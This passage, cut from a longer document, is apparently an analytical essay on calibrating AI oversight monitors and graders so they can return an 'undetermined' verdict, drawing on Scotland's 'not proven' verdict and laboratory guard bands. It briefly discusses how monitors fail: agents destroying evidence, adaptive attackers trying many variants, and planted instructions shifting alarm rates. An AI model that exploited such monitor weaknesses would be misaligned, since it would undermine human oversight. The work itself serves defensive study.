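Real systems also have to stop at some point. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies Wald's boundaries to debates between language models, and flags the result as "best-effort" if the debate crosses neither boundary by the last permitted round. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test that follows an agent's steps and accepts its default hypothesis if the run ends before there is enough evidence to reject it. By design, this test merges "could not determine" with the default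 verdict, though it keeps one of the two error rates under control.

### When the assumptions fail

Chow's rule needs known costs, a calibrated p and a reviewer who can resolve deferred cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that costs are usually unknown in practice, and its method instead limits how often a classifier may abstain. With a perfect reviewer, a wrong guess about either error cost moves only one edge of the abstention band. If a miss costs 1,000 rather than 100, the lower edge drops from 0.01 to 0.001 and the upper edge stays at 0.75. This could still add many cases to the reviewer's workload, because most of what an agent does is harmless and many cases may score between 0.001 and 0.01.

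Turan assigns a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should be blocked and 1 for escalating a safe one. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything, though Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change this.

Knowing how much worse a wrong action is than an escalation helps only if the model takes it into account. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions such as loan approvals, along with a stated accuracy for each prediction, and asked whether to act or escalate. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. By default, GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at a stated accuracy of about 53%, while the fitted line for Llama 3.3 70B showed it escalating most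 cases even at 100%.

Putting the 4-to-1 ratio in the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning brought it to 78.8%, and training the model to write out the expected-cost calculation brought it to nearly 100%. Since the calculation is one multiplication and a comparison, it seems simpler to have the model report p and let ordinary code apply the rule.

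The decision also depends on p, the estimated probability of a violation, which may be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If a monitor reports 0.005 for cases that are violations 5% of the time, it passes them at an expected cost of 5 each, when deferring would have cost 1. Overconfidence is especially harmful because it pushes scores towards 0 and 1, outside the range in which the tool defers, so the tool defers least often on the cases where it should defer most. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition they examined. Shaikh proves that the degree of miscalibration sets an upper bound on how far a policy's cost can exceed the best possible, and concludes that developers should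 improve calibration before they refine the decision rule. Checking calibration near 0.01 takes many labelled cases because violations are rare there.

The rule also fails if nobody acts on deferrals. Suppose the monitor sends doubtful commands to a queue that no one reads, and the commands run after ten minutes. Deferring is then always worse than passing the command at once, because it has the same expected loss, pM, plus the delay. If the system blocks unanswered commands instead, deferring has the same expected loss as failing the command, plus the delay.

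Under Chow's rule, the tool should choose pass or fail immediately in both versions of that queue. But the rule only considers the expected loss from the action taken in the current case. A monitor could block a command because blocking has the lowest expected loss and still record that the evidence did not show whether the command was a violation, and the rule assigns no value to that record.

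## The arguments for and against a separate verdict

Whether a tool's record should have two values or three is a separate question from whether the system's action must be binary or can include holding a case, asking someone or looking for more evidence. People often confuse the two. An engineer who objects that a command either runs or doesn't has made a fair point about the action, but it doesn't settle whether the log should have a third value.

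| | Two possible actions | More than two |
|---|---|---|
| **Two values in the record** | The monitor allows or blocks, and logs "pass" or "fail" | Doubtful cases go to a larger model, and the log shows only its pass or fail |
| **Three values in the record** | The monitor blocks doubtful commands and logs them as "undetermined" | The monitor asks the user about doubtful commands and logs them as "undetermined" |

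A system can record three verdicts and still choose between only two actions, as Scottish criminal courts did for nearly three centuries.

### Four positions

One argument for a third verdict is that a forced yes or no hides thin evidence from the people downstream. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, points out that a tool's output in a business workflow is a control signal, so a false "yes" may trigger an unauthorised action and a false "no" may block a valid one. Chandrasekaran's model returns YES, NO or TBD. Deferring a clear case usually leads to one unnecessary review, while acting on an unclear one may do harm that no review can undo. A third verdict also lets someone search for the undetermined cases affected if a lost log turns up, which would be impossible if those cases had been recorded as ordinary passes and fails.

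Others would have the tool report only a probability and let the user choose the cut-off. Apollo Research gives the main reason in its defence of severity scores. When one company builds a monitor and another uses it, a score lets the user decide how much risk to accept. Probabilities have the same advantage. A hospital and a games studio could set different deferral bands using the same probability, but neither could recover that probability from a verdict of "undetermined".

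Letting users set a cut-off works only if a score means the same thing whichever model produces it. In one of Apollo's cases, an agent committed a website token that was public by design, and the reference severity was 2. Two Gemini models scored it 1, GPT-5.5 scored it 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano scored it 8. If a user sets the cut-off at 7, what gets flagged depends on the model's bias as well as the user's tolerance for risk, and the user may not notice. Probabilities would also need to be checked for consistency across models.

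Another view is that doubt should count as a fail, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. With the weights used earlier (100 for a miss, 4 for a false alarm), failing is better than passing whenever p is above about 0.04. Precautionary safeguards for new models rest on similar reasoning. Counting doubt as a fail also gives teams a reason to record approvals properly, and it stops an agent from gaining anything by destroying evidence. This last argument is probably the strongest, because a developer who estimates p from accidental log failures will get a figure far too low for an agent that causes the failures itself.

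The opposite view is that doubt should count as a pass, because most activity is harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 commands are doubtful and that two of those 100 are violations. Failing all 100 prevents two misses, which avoids 200 units of harm, but it also blocks 98 harmless commands, which causes 392. The people harmed might include an engineer whose repair to a hospital's booking system is blocked. Criminal law also resolves doubt in favor of a pass. Laudan, in *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?* (2010), notes that the standard of proof in virtually all legal systems is deliberately very demanding, so "not guilty" means only that the prosecution has not proved guilt.

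These last two positions differ mostly over p and how much harm each kind of error does, and each is right for some tools. If ten of the 100 doubtful commands were violations, failing them all would be the less harmful policy. But both positions are about what to do with a doubtful command, and either is compatible with a three-valued record. To show that the record should have only two values, an opponent has to argue that the third is useless or harmful.

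### What the case for a third verdict has to establish

The argument for a third verdict has five premises:

1. Some cases are undetermined on the evidence at hand.
2. The best response to them differs from the best response to a pass or a fail.
3. A single score cannot carry that difference.
4. Tools will use the verdict where it fits.
5. Whoever receives it will act on it.

The best objection to the first premise comes from a lawyer quoted in *Lawyers oppose abolition of 'not proven' verdict* (Scottish Legal News). The lawyer argues that the prosecution either has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt or hasn't, and asks, "why do we have three answers to a binary question?" An overseer could likewise ask whether the evidence establishes a violation to the required standard. In the deleted-directory case, the answer is a definite no.

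Whether the evidence establishes a violation is a yes-or-no question, but an overseer can also ask whether it establishes that there was no violation. Suppose an agent needed the user's consent to act. If the log contains that consent, the evidence establishes that there was no violation. If the user's reply is lost, the evidence establishes neither a violation nor its absence. The two questions therefore produce three possible results, since the evidence can't establish both. The third verdict is useful only if someone needs the answer to the second question. A criminal court doesn't need it, because the court acquits whether innocence is proved or the evidence is inconclusive. But a developer who wants to know whether an agent respects permissions does, because sessions with lost logs would otherwise be counted as good behaviour.

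A critic of the second premise can say that every case ends in a binary action anyway. The payment goes out or it doesn't, and asking someone only postpones the choice. When the penalty for deferring is too high, Chow's rule never recommends it, so the best response to a doubtful case is to treat it as a pass or a fail.

That is true of the immediate action, but the follow-up can still differ. After a clear violation, the developer should change the agent. After the deletion with the lost reply, the developer should ask the user what happened and repair the log storage. Retraining the agent at that point would be premature. If nobody has time to follow up, the third verdict only makes the record more accurate.

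### Two invoices with the same score

To test the third premise, suppose an agent is about to pay two invoices, and a well-calibrated monitor gives each a 0.5 probability of being fraudulent.

For invoice A, the finance team phoned the supplier to check the bank details, but the log of the call is on a server that the monitor hasn't queried. Fetching it costs 0.1 and would settle the matter. For invoice B, the monitor already has every record. The phone call confirmed the bank details, but the invoice came from an email address that fraudsters have used before, and half of the past invoices with this combination were fraudulent. A reviewer would cost 1 and have nothing new to read.

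| | Expected cost of passing now | Expected cost of failing now | Expected cost of looking further first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice A | 50 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Invoice B | 50 | 2 | 3 |

The system should fetch the log for A and block B at once. Looking further at B costs 3, because the system pays the reviewer 1 and then blocks the invoice anyway, at an expected cost of 2. One number is therefore not enough, as the premise states, because a rule based only on "0.5" has to treat the invoices alike. If it blocks both, it wastes 1.9 on A, and if it looks further at both, it wastes 1 on B.

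A defender of scores has a good reply, which is to report a second number alongside p. This number is how much looking further would reduce the expected loss, before subtracting the cost of looking. It is 2 for A, because the log would remove the whole expected loss, and zero for B. With both numbers, the user can choose correctly in both cases.

The reply succeeds, but the example also weakens the case for a third verdict, because a monitor that returned a bare "undetermined" for both invoices would hide the same difference. Xu similarly complains that abstention research often puts every non-answer into a single reject option. Xu instead uses separate labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence. The invoice example supports attaching a reason to the output, whether the output is a word or a number.

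The choice between a separate verdict and a probability with a note is then mostly practical. Someone who receives "0.5, log not fetched" can easily apply a cut-off and discard the note, and software that reads only the number will do this by default. Turning "undetermined, log not fetched" into a pass takes a more deliberate decision. This gives the separate verdict a modest advantage, though a tool can report both the verdict and the probability.

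### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

The last two premises are about behaviour. Scotland's courts offer some evidence on both, because until the end of 2025 a Scottish jury could return "guilty", "not guilty" or "not proven". "Not guilty" and "not proven" were both acquittals with the same legal effect. *Beyond Doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) recounts how this system arose by accident. Seventeenth-century juries ruled on whether individual facts were proven. A case in 1728 restored their right to find someone not guilty, but the older wording stayed in use. Judges did not explain the difference to juries, and the appeal court warned that trying to explain it was "highly dangerous". Between 2015 and 2020, "not proven" made up 30.5% of jury acquittals.

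The largest study of the verdict is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, published in 2019. It put 863 members of the public on 64 mock juries. Each jury watched a filmed rape or assault trial of about an hour, then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half the juries could choose between two verdicts and half between three. The researchers also varied the size of the jury (12 or 15) and the majority it needed, which gave 16 combinations with four juries each. They wrote both trials to be ambiguous, so that jurors would have to think about the difference between the two acquittals.

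| Verdicts available | Not guilty | Not proven | Guilty or no verdict reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (32 juries) | 24 | – | 8 |
| Three (32 juries) | 2 | 24 | 6 |

"Not proven" almost entirely replaced "not guilty", while the number of acquittals changed little, from 24 to 26. With so few juries, the study could have detected only a large difference. The Scottish Government did find that individual jurors were significantly less likely to favour "guilty" when "not proven" was available. When the researchers analysed the two trials separately, the effect was significant only for the assault trial.

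Supporters of the verdict thought it protected innocent people, because a jury tempted to convict in a borderline case could choose it instead. Chalmers and colleagues reply that the extra acquittals may equally be of guilty people, and the study can't show which, since the trial was scripted and nobody was actually guilty or innocent.

Supporters also argued that the "not proven" verdict gave people useful information. Scots law requires two sources of evidence for the crucial facts, so a jury might fully believe a woman who said she had been raped and still have to acquit. She could take "not proven" to mean that the jury hadn't thought she was lying. Some mock jurors said they meant this by it. But 15 people whose own cases had ended in "not proven" took little comfort from it when one of the researchers spoke to them in ten interviews and a focus group. One compared it to scoring 49%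 on a test with a pass mark of 50%. This is a small sample, and nobody can know how the same people would have felt about "not guilty".

A much older complaint is that the verdict lets juries avoid the decision. The judge Lord Cockburn made it in 1846, and some of the mock jurors called the verdict a "cop-out" or proposed it to end a deadlock. Chalmers and colleagues, who had worked on the 2019 study, conclude that jurors used it to end deliberations prematurely. The averages don't support this very well. According to the Scottish Government, juries with three verdicts deliberated for 45 minutes on average and juries with two for 46. Both groups also raised about the same number of points of evidence. Some juries probably did use the verdict to avoid deciding, but not often enough to affect these figures.

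The charge that nobody knew what the verdict meant has better support. When asked what a jury should do if it thinks the accused is guilty but the evidence falls short, 70% of participants chose "not proven". Other jurors used it when they couldn't make up their minds, and one asked a researcher whether it meant that the jury had split evenly. In the rape trial, 64% of the jurors who initially favoured it mentioned missing or insufficient evidence, and 28% mentioned difficulty choosing between the two accounts. The same verdict therefore covered two problems, which are roughly those of invoice A and invoice B.

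Whiteley (2024), in *The Three-Verdict Problem*, counts eight plausible legal meanings of "not proven" and argues that a jury should return "guilty" if it believes the accused committed the crime, "not guilty" if it believes the accused did not, and "not proven" if it believes neither. This use of "not proven" is close to the definition of "undetermined" used for oversight tools.

Chalmers and colleagues object that such a clear definition would make matters worse by turning an informal stigma into an official one. The state would be announcing its doubts about a person after failing to prove its case. They cite rulings by the European Court of Human Rights that countries violated the presumption of innocence when their courts refused compensation to acquitted people because suspicion remained. Their argument implies that a third verdict can do harm merely by being on record, even when it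 changes no action.

On 17 September 2025 the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the not proven verdict by passing the Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025. The vote was 71 to 46, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025). The abolition took effect for new trials on 1 January 2026. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary, Angela Constance, said the verdict was widely misunderstood, distressed complainers and left a lingering stigma on the accused.

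Many lawyers remained unconvinced. John Scott QC had told Scottish Legal News that the mock-jury research did not justify changing fair-trial safeguards, and the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) still described the verdict as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice. Partly in response to such concerns, the same Act raised the majority needed to convict from 8 of 15 jurors to 10. The equivalent for an oversight tool would be to remove the "could not determine" verdict and raise the threshold for a fail.

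### Whether anyone will use the verdict or act on it

Scotland's "not proven" verdict had no agreed definition, came without a reason, and led to no further action. Developers can avoid all three faults in AI oversight, but stigma is harder to avoid when a record concerns a person. A note that a user's account shows "possible misuse, undetermined" could stigmatize that user much as "not proven" stigmatized an acquitted defendant, and there may be good reason to delete it or to keep it from anyone who might read it as an accusation. Stigma is a much weaker objection when the record is about an agent's deletion of a directory.

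Critics can object to the fourth premise, that tools will use the verdict where it fits, on the grounds that a tool may overuse "undetermined" because it is never plainly wrong, much as juries are accused of using the third verdict as a cop-out. They can also object that a tool may use it too seldom. Xu finds that AI graders sometimes pick a side even when their instructions allow them not to. The Scottish juries used the third verdict heavily, but their trials were designed to be ambiguous, so their choices can't show whether they would have avoided it in clear cases.

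One reply to both objections is that developers can train a tool to recognise undetermined cases and then test it. Chandrasekaran trained a model on examples that included the label TBD and tested it on 44,597 others. The results were measured by F1, which combines the share of a label's true cases that the model finds with the share of its findings that are right. A perfect score is 1, and the model scored 0.80 on TBD, 0.83 on YES and 0.85 on NO. So a model can learn TBD nearly as well as the other two labels, at least when the test resembles the training data. A better test would mix clear cases with ones that people have independently judged undecidable. A tool that uses the verdict well should return it often on the undecidable cases and rarely on the clear ones, and its selective error should fall as its coverage does.

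The fifth premise, that someone will act on the verdict, did not hold in Scotland, more or less by design. A "not proven" verdict did not reopen the investigation, and it gave the prosecution no better chance of a retrial than "not guilty" did. One complainer said that feeling believed had helped momentarily, but that the verdict meant nothing in the end because it had no effect on the accused man's life. An AI monitor's "undetermined" could also have no effect if it goes to a queue that nobody reads, or to a user who approves nearly everything.

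The best answer is to decide how to handle a "could not determine" verdict before the tool goes into use. The verdict should go to a particular person or system, with a reason, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if no one replies. Even then, people may not follow the plan. Checking this would require measuring how often reviewers reply, whether they catch violations that the tool alone would have passed, and whether they keep doing so as the number of requests grows. If the verdict goes to another program or into a published statistic, evaluators should check whether the next step keeps it separate or converts it to a pass or a fail.

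## Setting the thresholds and checking that they hold

Chow's rule gives both thresholds if the developer knows how bad each kind of error is and can trust the tool's probabilities. Often neither condition holds. The developer can instead choose a tolerable error rate, then use cases with known answers to find thresholds that meet it.

### Error, coverage and ranking

*Selective error* is the error rate among the cases a tool passed or failed. A tool can usually lower it by deciding fewer cases, so the figure means little without the coverage, which is the share of cases decided. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers as right or wrong and gives its confidence in each mark, and people have already marked the same answers. The developer accepts the marks whose confidence reaches a threshold and records the other answers as undetermined.

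| Confidence threshold | Accepted marks | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 20% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.85 | 500 | 50% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 80% | 80 | 10% |
| none | 1,000 | 100% | 200 | 20% |

The *error–coverage curve* plots selective error against coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, plot accuracy instead of error and compare each curve with the best one possible. The grader in the table is right 800 times in 1,000. If every right mark had higher confidence than every wrong one, selective error would stay at zero up to 80% coverage, then rise to 20% at full coverage. In general, the lowest possible selective error for a tool with overall accuracy a is 1 − a/c at any coverage c above a.

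The curve depends only on how the confidences rank the marks, not on whether they are calibrated. If the grader lowered all its confidences without changing their order, the developer could lower the threshold and accept the same marks. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured both ranking and calibration for GPT-4 as it chose the better of two summaries. Two ways of extracting its confidence each ranked a right choice above a wrong one about 73% of the time, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for one and 0.08 for the other.

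The property that abstention needs depends on where the threshold comes from. If the developer tunes it on labelled cases, how the scores rank those cases matters. In tests on image recognition, Rabanser and Papernot found that a standard rescaling of the scores improved calibration but barely changed the accuracy-coverage curve. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the ranking and improved the curve.

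Calibration matters when the threshold is calculated from costs or set equal to the target. Jung and colleagues tried setting it equal to a target of 90% agreement with people, accepting every GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 42% of 1,000 runs reached the target. Shaikh's advice to improve calibration first is therefore sound for thresholds calculated from costs, but less urgent for tuned ones.

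A monitor can also rank an agent's runs well overall but poorly at the end of the scale where the threshold lies. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that ranked unsafe runs above safe ones 92% of the time. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A developer who wants at most 5% selective error might pick the threshold of 0.85, where exactly 5% of the accepted marks were wrong. But the next 500 accepted marks could easily contain more errors. *SCOPE* (2026), which deals with graders that compare two answers, gives the same warning about thresholds tuned on past cases. A more careful procedure allows for luck in the sample:

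1. Collect cases like those the tool will meet, keep them out of its training, and label them.
2. Pick a candidate threshold and count the accepted verdicts, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective error.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and keep the one with the widest coverage whose bound is within the target.

The usual choice for the third step is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. It is the error rate p at which a sample of n verdicts would contain k or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

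Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

At a threshold of 0.95, there are 4 errors in 200 accepted verdicts. The observed error rate is 2% and its upper 95% confidence bound is about 4.5%, so this threshold meets a 5% target with 95% confidence. At a threshold of 0.85, there are 25 errors in 500 accepted verdicts and the bound is about 6.9%, so this threshold does not meet the target.

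The fourth step creates a problem because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so a developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most attractive one is likely to pick one that looked good by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 100 candidates, each bound may be too low only 0.05% of the time, and the bound for 4 errors in 200 rises to about 7.6%. Even with only the table's four rows as candidates, it rises to 5.5%, and no threshold meets the target.

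That correction is often too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. Jung and colleagues instead use *fixed-sequence testing*, which starts at the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the target. This method can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by mistake. A single test allows that at most 5% of the time, so the 5% doesn't need to be divided among the thresholds. In the table, the method accepts 0.95, rejects 0.85 and stops.

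The sequence can also end too soon if the strictest threshold accepts too few marks. If it accepts only 20 and all are right, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 14%. The developer should start at a threshold that accepts enough marks, and choose it before counting any errors.

### Looking for evidence before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this kind of calibration to graders that check factual answers. The grader first judges an answer from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is below one threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the grader judge again. The system then uses a second threshold to decide whether to accept the new verdict or abstain.

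They tested four small open models as graders, on answers that two models gave to 2,000 questions from each of four public collections. In each of 100 random splits, half the questions set the thresholds and half tested them. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B grading its own answers, with a target of 20% selective error:

| Questions | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Selective error with search | Coverage with search and Bonferroni correction |
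|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

Most of the reduction in undetermined cases on HotpotQA came from the second prompt and its threshold rather than the search. When Badshah and colleagues ran the second prompt with the space for search results left empty, coverage still rose from 5% to 57%. Adding the search results raised it by another 17 points. Coverage reached only 7% when they simply asked the grader whether its first verdict was correct.

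The 20% error target is also lenient. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the grader with search had an overall error rate below 20%, so it never had to abstain. With a 5% target, coverage (the share of cases where it gave a verdict) fell to 12% on TriviaQA and to zero on the other three datasets.

The last column of the table shows what is lost when the correction is applied. With 1,000 calibration questions, there can be up to a million pairs of thresholds to try, and the main results omit the correction. Badshah and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that the average selective error stayed within the target in every combination they tested, and that the correction is far too strict for thresholds that accept nearly the same cases. Both points are fair, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for 95% of calibrations, and an average error of 18% with a spread of one or two points probably leaves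 some individual splits above 20%.

*Trust or Escalate* provides better evidence on this, because Jung and colleagues counted how many runs met the target. Their graders predict which of two answers most people would prefer, and doubtful cases pass up a cascade from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For summaries, with a target of 90% agreement at 90% confidence, the cascade gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs. When the researchers used GPT-4 alone and set the threshold using the observed error rather than an upper bound on the error, coverage was 57.7% but only 47.5% of runs met the target. The bound therefore reduced coverage only slightly here and made runs far more likely to meet the target.

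The cascade also tended to abstain where people disagreed more. In a sample of chatbot answers, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the cases it judged, compared with 82% on the cases where it abstained. More evidence might not settle many of the cases where it abstained.

Any such guarantee is only as good as the labels. Badshah and colleagues mostly used another language model to decide which answers were right. When they counted only exact matches with the reference answer as correct, one grader's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero.

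### Prediction sets and live alarms

*Conformal prediction* is a related method that returns a set of labels instead of one. For each labelled calibration case, the developer subtracts the tool's score for the true label from 1. With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these values. For a new case, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the tool's score is no higher than the cut-off.

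Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 and the tool gives a probability p that a command is a violation. The set includes "violation" if p is at least 0.3 and "harmless" if p is at most 0.7. From 0.3 to 0.7 it includes both labels, which amounts to "cannot tell". With a cut-off below 0.5, some sets are empty because neither label fits the case well enough.

The method guarantees that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, on average over calibrations, but it does not limit selective error. If 800 of 1,000 sets hold both labels, those 800 always contain the true label. The other 200, which hold a single label, could then be wrong half the time and overall coverage would still be 90%. A developer who wants to rely on the single-label sets has to measure their error separately.

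Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a relative of this method, *conformal risk control*, to stop a model while it is still writing. Another model, the verifier, scores the output for safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. To limit false alarms to a rate ε, they run the monitor on n safe outputs and choose the highest threshold for which

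(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where k is the number of safe outputs that set off an alarm at any step. With 199 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, up to nine may do so. This guarantee, too, holds only on average over calibrations. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound, as before.

In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit. That limit does not restrict how many bad outputs are missed, and the share caught varied widely. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives approximate figures for a permitted false alarm rate of 20%. The monitor, called CRC Monitor in the summary, caught about 80% of one model's wrong solutions to maths problems and nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset, but only 32% of the harmful conversations in another. The more complex E-valuator caught 54% of those conversations,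 but later on average. Schirmer and colleagues attribute such differences largely to the verifier.

They also calibrate thresholds that limit misses, by applying the same formula to unsafe outputs. They treat the two limits as alternatives, but a developer could use both to get a third verdict. The monitor would fail an output whose score drops below the false-alarm threshold, pass one whose score never drops below the miss threshold, and return "undetermined" for anything in between. If the miss threshold is the lower of the two, one threshold can satisfy both limits and there is no undetermined range.

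Both limits need enough data. With a limit of 1%, the formula requires at least 99 calibration cases, even if k is zero. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, had only 50 of the 99 cases it needed, and the calibration produced a monitor that never abstained. Gao's procedure is safer when data is short because it sets no threshold.

### Where the guarantees stop

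All these methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases so closely that shuffling the two together would make no difference. A new model, a new kind of task or a new group of users can break that assumption. In Gao's tests on an agent exposed to planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow a false alarm rate of 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Rabanser and Papernot found that their classifiers' curves fell further below the ideal as they distorted images more heavily, so that abstaining no longer picked out the hard cases.

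Some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on another, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, and selective error stayed below the target even though the pages had changed a good deal. Developers can't be sure beforehand whether a change is harmful, so they need to keep labelling new cases, including some that the tool passed with confidence.

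Thresholds are harder to set against an adversary who adapts. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of past attacks, and an attacker can privately test 100 independent variants of a new one. The chance that at least one variant gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and the attacker will use that variant. The monitor's calibration is nearly irrelevant to this attack, even though it was correct for the old ones. *ConfGuard* instead guarantees a limit on how far an attack that evades the monitor can shift the agent's prediction. This limit doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed, but it is much easier to state when the agent is predicting a machine's remaining life than when it is holding a conversation.

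Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm even without an adversary. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false alarm rate and a harmless session contains ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Calibration therefore has to treat the whole session as one case, as Schirmer and colleagues do by counting an alarm at any step as an alarm for the session. Treating the session as one case also means that ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten independent calibration cases.

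### When violations are rare

A tool can have a very low selective error and still miss every violation. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 20 are violations, and two tools check them.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10,000 (20 violations) | 9,000 (1 violation) |
| Undetermined | 0 | 960 (4 violations) |
| Failed | 0 | 40 (15 violations) |
| Coverage | 100% | 90.4% |
| Selective error | 0.20% | 0.29% |
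| Violations passed | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Tool A passes everything. It beats Tool B on both coverage and selective error, and a search for the widest coverage under a 2% error limit would choose it. Real error limits can also allow this. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) sets two thresholds, sends clauses that fall between them to human review, and allows at most 2% error on the clauses that the system decides alone. Only about 0.6% of the clauses are positive, so a system that called every clause negative would also meet the limit. Atri's classifier found about 98% of the positives in its best configuration, but the error limit did not require it to.

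The remedy is a separate limit on misses, measured only among violations, which requires labelled examples of them. To show with 95% confidence that a tool passes no more than a share m of violations, the developer must test it on n violations and find that it passes none, where (1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. For a limit of 5%, n is 59. For 1% it is 299, and at the rate in the table a developer would have to label about 150,000 ordinary commands to find that many. Most developers will stage violations instead. The guarantee then covers staged violations, and applies to real ones only if the tool handles both kinds alike.

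An average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one kind of work. If 95% of a tool's verdicts concern code and 5% concern payments, error rates of 1% on code and 21% on payments average 2%. Separate limits for each kind of work would expose this, but each limit needs its own calibration cases.

### Guard bands in testing laboratories

Laboratories that test physical products have long had to give verdicts on uncertain measurements, and ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) set out how to do so. Suppose a bolt may be at most 10.00 mm wide, and the laboratory's measurements are accurate to within 0.10 mm about 95% of the time. A bolt that measures exactly 10.00 mm has a 50% chance of being too wide. The laboratory can set a *guard band*, a safety margin next to the limit, and pass only bolts that measure less than 9.90 mm. The chance that such a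 bolt is too wide is below 2.5%. Widening the margin to 0.15 mm brings that chance below 0.16%.

With only two verdicts, the guard band causes doubtful bolts to fail. ILAC also describes a version with four verdicts: pass below 9.90 mm, conditional pass up to 10.00, conditional fail up to 10.10, and fail above that. The two conditional verdicts together cover the undetermined band, and the customer can still see which side of the limit the measurement fell on.

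The margin can also protect the person being checked. Anti-doping laboratories add a guard band above the permitted level before they report a violation, and police can allow a similar margin above the speed limit before they issue a ticket. Similar reasoning supports setting the margin in the user's favor when an oversight tool can suspend their account.

AI developers can't simply copy the method, because a laboratory knows how far its instrument tends to be off. When seven models scored the same coding session for Apollo Research, their severity scores ran from 2 to 7, so a guard band wide enough to cover that spread would take up half of a ten-point scale. Running one monitor several times would reveal its random variation but not an error that it makes every time. A guard band also deals only with imprecise measurement, so it wouldn't help in the deleted-directory case, where the thing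 the monitor needs to measure is gone.

Laboratories also distinguish the average risk across all accepted items from the risk for a single item. ILAC warns that a rule with an average risk of 2% may still pass an item whose risk is close to 50%. Selective error is also an average. In the grader's table, the threshold of 0.70 gives a selective error of 10%, but about 18% of the marks with confidence between 0.70 and 0.85 are wrong (55 of 300). Anyone about to act on one serious case should look at the error rate among cases with similar scores.

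The easiest laboratory practice to borrow is setting the decision rule before measuring. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains that a limit such as "at most 10.00 mm" is not enough to define a valid decision rule. The international standard for laboratories requires the laboratory to agree with the customer on how it will treat uncertainty, and ILAC expects them to do so before any measurement. The report must then state the rule, unless the specification already contains it. If AI developers published their target, calibration cases and candidate thresholds before running the calibration, readers could check how many thresholds they had tried and whether the bound accounted for that number.

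## Monitors and safety classifiers that can ask a person

A monitor that checks commands before they run can ask the user about a doubtful one. In the deleted-directory case, it would have asked before the deletion, and the user's answer would have supplied the missing evidence. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a monitor trained to do this. It reads the user's task, the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and sometimes a short note on the user's preferences. It returns "execute", "ask" or "refuse", with a reason and, for "ask", a question for the user.

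### Execute, ask or refuse

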